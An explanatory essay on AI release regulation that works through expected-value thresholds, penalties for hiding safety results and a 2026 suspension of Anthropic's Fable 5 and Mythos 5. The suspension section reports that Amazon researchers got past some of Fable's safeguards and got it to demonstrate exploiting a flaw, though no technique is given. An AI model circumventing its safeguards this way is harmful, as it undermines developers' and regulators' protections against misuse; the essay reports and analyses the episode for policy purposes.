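A 99% threshold is hard to reach. A model that starts with an 80% probability of being safe would have to pass three independent tests as good as the one in the first Bayes example, which 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones pass.

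A limited release changes the calculation. Suppose releasing the model only to vetted companies would bring $200 million in benefits if the model is safe and cause $1 billion in harm if it isn't.

| Probability that the model is safe | Expected value of full release | Expected value of limited release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −$4,250 million | −$100 million | Refuse |
| 90% | −$1,100 million | $80 million | Limited release |
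| 95.5% | $55 million | $146 million | Limited release |
| 98% | $580 million | $176 million | Full release |

The regulator should refuse release if the probability that the model is safe is below 83.3%, permit a limited release if it is between 83.3% and 96%, and permit a full release if it is higher. A limited release helps in the middle range because it cuts the harm by 95% and the benefit by only 80%.

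The power to withdraw a model also lowers the threshold. Suppose the regulator could only allow full release or refuse it. If a prompt withdrawal would prevent half the damage, the threshold would fall from 95.2% to 90.9%. It would stay at 95.2% for a developer that published the weights.

A regulator should order more tests only if a result could change its decision. The 30-day test in the $20 billion example passes 90% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. If a model is 80% likely to be safe before the test, passing raises that to 90%, which is enough for a limited release. If it is 50% likely to be safe, passing raises that only to 69%, so the regulator should refuse release at once or tell the developer to fix the model before anyone spends a month testing it.

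### When a result is missing

Suppose a filing has no biology results for a model that otherwise looks 95% likely to be safe. If developers omit these results for 10% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones, the probability that the model is safe falls to 76%. If the law requires the test, so that only 1% of safe models lack a result while the rate for dangerous models stays at 60%, the probability falls to 24%. Regulators should therefore treat a missing result as stronger evidence of danger when the law requires the test.

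A regulator can reasonably refuse any release until it receives a required result, since an honest developer can usually supply the result and is only delayed. But if no good test exists for a danger, treating a missing result as evidence of that danger would block every model. The regulator must then rely on its prior estimate of the risk and on release conditions such as monitoring.

Reading silence as danger also achieves nothing unless the regulator can refuse a release, which SB 53 doesn't let California do.

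A regulator with the power to refuse a release must also be willing to use it. Suppose a full release is worth $100 million to a developer, but disclosing its safety evidence would get it only a limited release worth $60 million. If the developer stays silent, it gets the full release unless the regulator refuses, so it gains by disclosing only if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 40%. A developer whose evidence would lead to refusal has nothing to lose by staying silent.

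The regulator will often be tempted to allow a release even when the developer has stayed silent. If 97% of silent developers' models are safe, releasing one has an expected value of $370 million. Refusing would give up that value now so that later developers disclose, and customers and politicians would complain. A law that forbids release until the filing is complete would remove that choice from the regulator.

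MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Unless the review period pauses while the government waits for evidence, a developer could answer questions slowly until time ran out.

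### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that hiding a bad result saves a developer a 30-day delay that would cost it $300 million, and that the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out. Hiding the result stops being profitable only if 20% of the penalty is at least $300 million, so the penalty must be at least

$300 million ÷ 0.2 = $1.5 billion.

If disclosing the result would have led to a refusal that cost the developer $1 billion, the penalty for concealing it would have to be $5 billion. The legal maximums are much lower. The last column of the table gives the longest delay for which each fine would still deter concealment, assuming that delay costs the developer $10 million a day and that a euro equals a dollar.

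| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 20% chance of discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for a company with €20 billion of turnover | €600 million | €120 million | 12 days |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 | 29 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 | 29 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $600,000 | 86 minutes |

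A company would need about $50 billion of turnover before the EU's maximum penalty reached $1.5 billion. To reach the same amount in California, a prosecutor would have to prove 1,500 separate violations.

A much smaller penalty can deter open defiance, because the regulator can see at once that a model is still on sale. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher figure is twice what the developer in the example loses from each day of delay, so the developer would obey.

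A developer caught hiding a safety result may lose customers or have to withdraw the model, and the larger these losses, the smaller the fine needed to deter concealment. But shareholders bear the costs, and the executive who hid the result may not. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed making executives sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

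The regulator also has to keep sanctions low for incidents that developers report. With a $1.5 billion penalty and a 20% chance of discovery, hiding an incident costs $300 million on average. If reporting it led to $400 million of sanctions, a developer would still lose less by hiding it.

### Raising the chance of discovery

Raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 50% would cut the necessary penalty from $1.5 billion to $600 million.

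Employees may be the best source. Suppose thirty people know about an incident and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). Good legal protection that doubled each person's chance would raise this to 45%. If the company dismissed someone for talking and each person's chance fell to 0.2%, it would drop to 6%, and the necessary penalty would be about $5.1 billion. (These sums assume that people decide independently. Colleagues who share the same fears are more likely to all stay silent.)

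Random audits can find incidents that no employee reports. If the regulator audits one filing in five and an audit finds a hidden result 60% of the time, the chance of discovery is 12%. Audits depend on the developer keeping its logs, so the penalty for destroying logs has to be at least as large as the penalty for hiding what they contain.

Incident reports from customers, cloud companies and victims let the regulator check the developer's own reports. If these outside reports expose another 10% of hidden incidents, the total chance of discovery, including audits and the 26% chance from employees, rises to about 41%. The necessary penalty then falls to roughly $720 million, which is still more than the EU could impose on the company in the table.

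### Liability and limited assets

Liability to victims can make up some of the difference. Suppose the hidden problem has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. A developer that had to pay for all of it would expect to lose $1 billion by hiding the problem, which outweighs the $300 million it saves. But if the developer has only $2 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $100 million. A $1 billion fine with a 20% chance of discovery raises the expected loss to about $300 million, just enough to deter concealment.

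Fines and liability work in different circumstances. A regulator can fine a developer for hiding a danger even if it never hurts anyone. Liability doesn't require an inspector to find the hidden result, because the damage leads people to sue, although they still have to trace it to the model.

A company can't pay more in fines or damages than it has. A developer with $500 million can't pay a $1.5 billion fine, so the chance of discovery would have to be at least 60% to deter it. If it had less than $300 million, no fine would be enough, even if discovery were certain. And a company that had gone bankrupt compensating victims couldn't also pay a fine. For small developers with dangerous models, the regulator has to rely more on refusing permission to release, or require insurance before release.

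### When weak rules backfire

A safety rule can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer invests in safety and performance first, the specialist then invests further in both, and they share the revenue.

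This example uses invented numbers and keeps only the safety part. Each point of safety brings in $2 million of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Adding x points costs a company (x²/20) million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds 10 points, because further points would cost it more than its share of the revenue they bring in.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
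|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 16 for the specialist | 0 | 16 | 16 | $16 million | $3.2 million |
| 12 for the developer | 12 | 10 | 22 | $14.8 million | $17 million |
| 12 for the developer, 24 for the specialist | 12 | 12 | 24 | $16.8 million | $16.8 million |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 16 points from any starting point, so it does nothing and collects its share of the revenue. The product ends up less safe than it would with no rule. In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each was willing to do more if it could rely on the other, and the rule ensures that it can.

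Laufer and colleagues find that a rule can backfire only if it demands no more safety than the companies would have reached anyway, and that a rule targeting the developer alone never backfires. They also prove that backfiring rules exist whenever costs are quadratic, as in the example, and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation.

In this model, the regulator can measure safety exactly and enforce the minimum. Companies also earn more from safer products, which may not be true if the harm falls on bystanders. If customers paid nothing for safety, companies would make little voluntary investment for a weak rule to displace. The model is still a good reason not to put all the duties on the hospitals and banks that use AI models while leaving the most capable developers unregulated.

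### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, although it had no settled threshold or procedure for doing so. Herrera and Nolan (2026) give the most detailed account in *The week that changed AI*.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the later export limits to that concern.

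On June 2, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with new models before sharing them with other partners. MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly ruled out using this framework for mandatory licensing. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times about the coming launch and that the government had not objected.

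Anthropic released the models on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

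A company source said the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. An administration official said officials had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence before exporting a specified item. American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

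Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. And someone who types a question never receives the model's weights or code. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

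Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the export controls on Anthropic's models by writing that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and the chief executive had refused (Fortune, 2026). An official told Fox Business that the company's response had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said the first call had included no details.

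Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. It also said that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in law.

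More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi agreed that there had been no real jailbreak but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) objected that the order wasn't based on any systematic evaluation and that OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.5 faced no such order.

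The decision should depend on how much harm Fable made possible beyond what models already on sale allowed. If the technique unlocked only what GPT-5.5 could do, a suspension would have prevented almost no harm. If it unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, as officials told Fox Business, even a small chance of misuse could justify a suspension.

A government can have good reason to suspend a model before it knows whether a breach is real. Suppose a three-day suspension costs $30 million and a real breach would do $1 billion of damage in that time. Suspending is worthwhile if the chance of a real breach is above 3%. A suspension of more than two weeks is harder to justify, because officials could have tried the same prompts on other models much sooner.

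According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and Anthropic then found that every other model it tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran this test itself, but others can repeat it.

### How access came back

Anthropic and the government talked almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

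Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*. A conditional release that the government can reverse is a sensible kind of decision, but the two sides negotiated this one after the launch, under threat of penalties.

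Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the government had agreed to such a scale before June, the argument could have been about a jailbreak's score.

The episode may also discourage people from reporting flaws. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about their company having "snitched". A company that finds a small flaw in a partner's model now knows that mentioning it could get the product taken off the market.

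OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in the same month at the White House's request, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

### Putting the decision into law

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care and a power to block releases, and that their draft would also override state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that, by December 4, Congress had three other serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws.

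| Bill | How it would work |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies test models before internal or external use, against government standards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |

Sexton complained that the July version of the FRONTIER Act did not require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. A regulator with only an emergency power has to wait for a phone call like Jassy's before it can act. He wants decisions to block a model to expire after a set time and to be reversible where possible. Such a rule would have forced the government to justify keeping Fable offline.

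Any of these bills would need the signature of a president who has encouraged "self-policing", as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, a secretary might again have to decide, without agreed standards, whether to halt a model.
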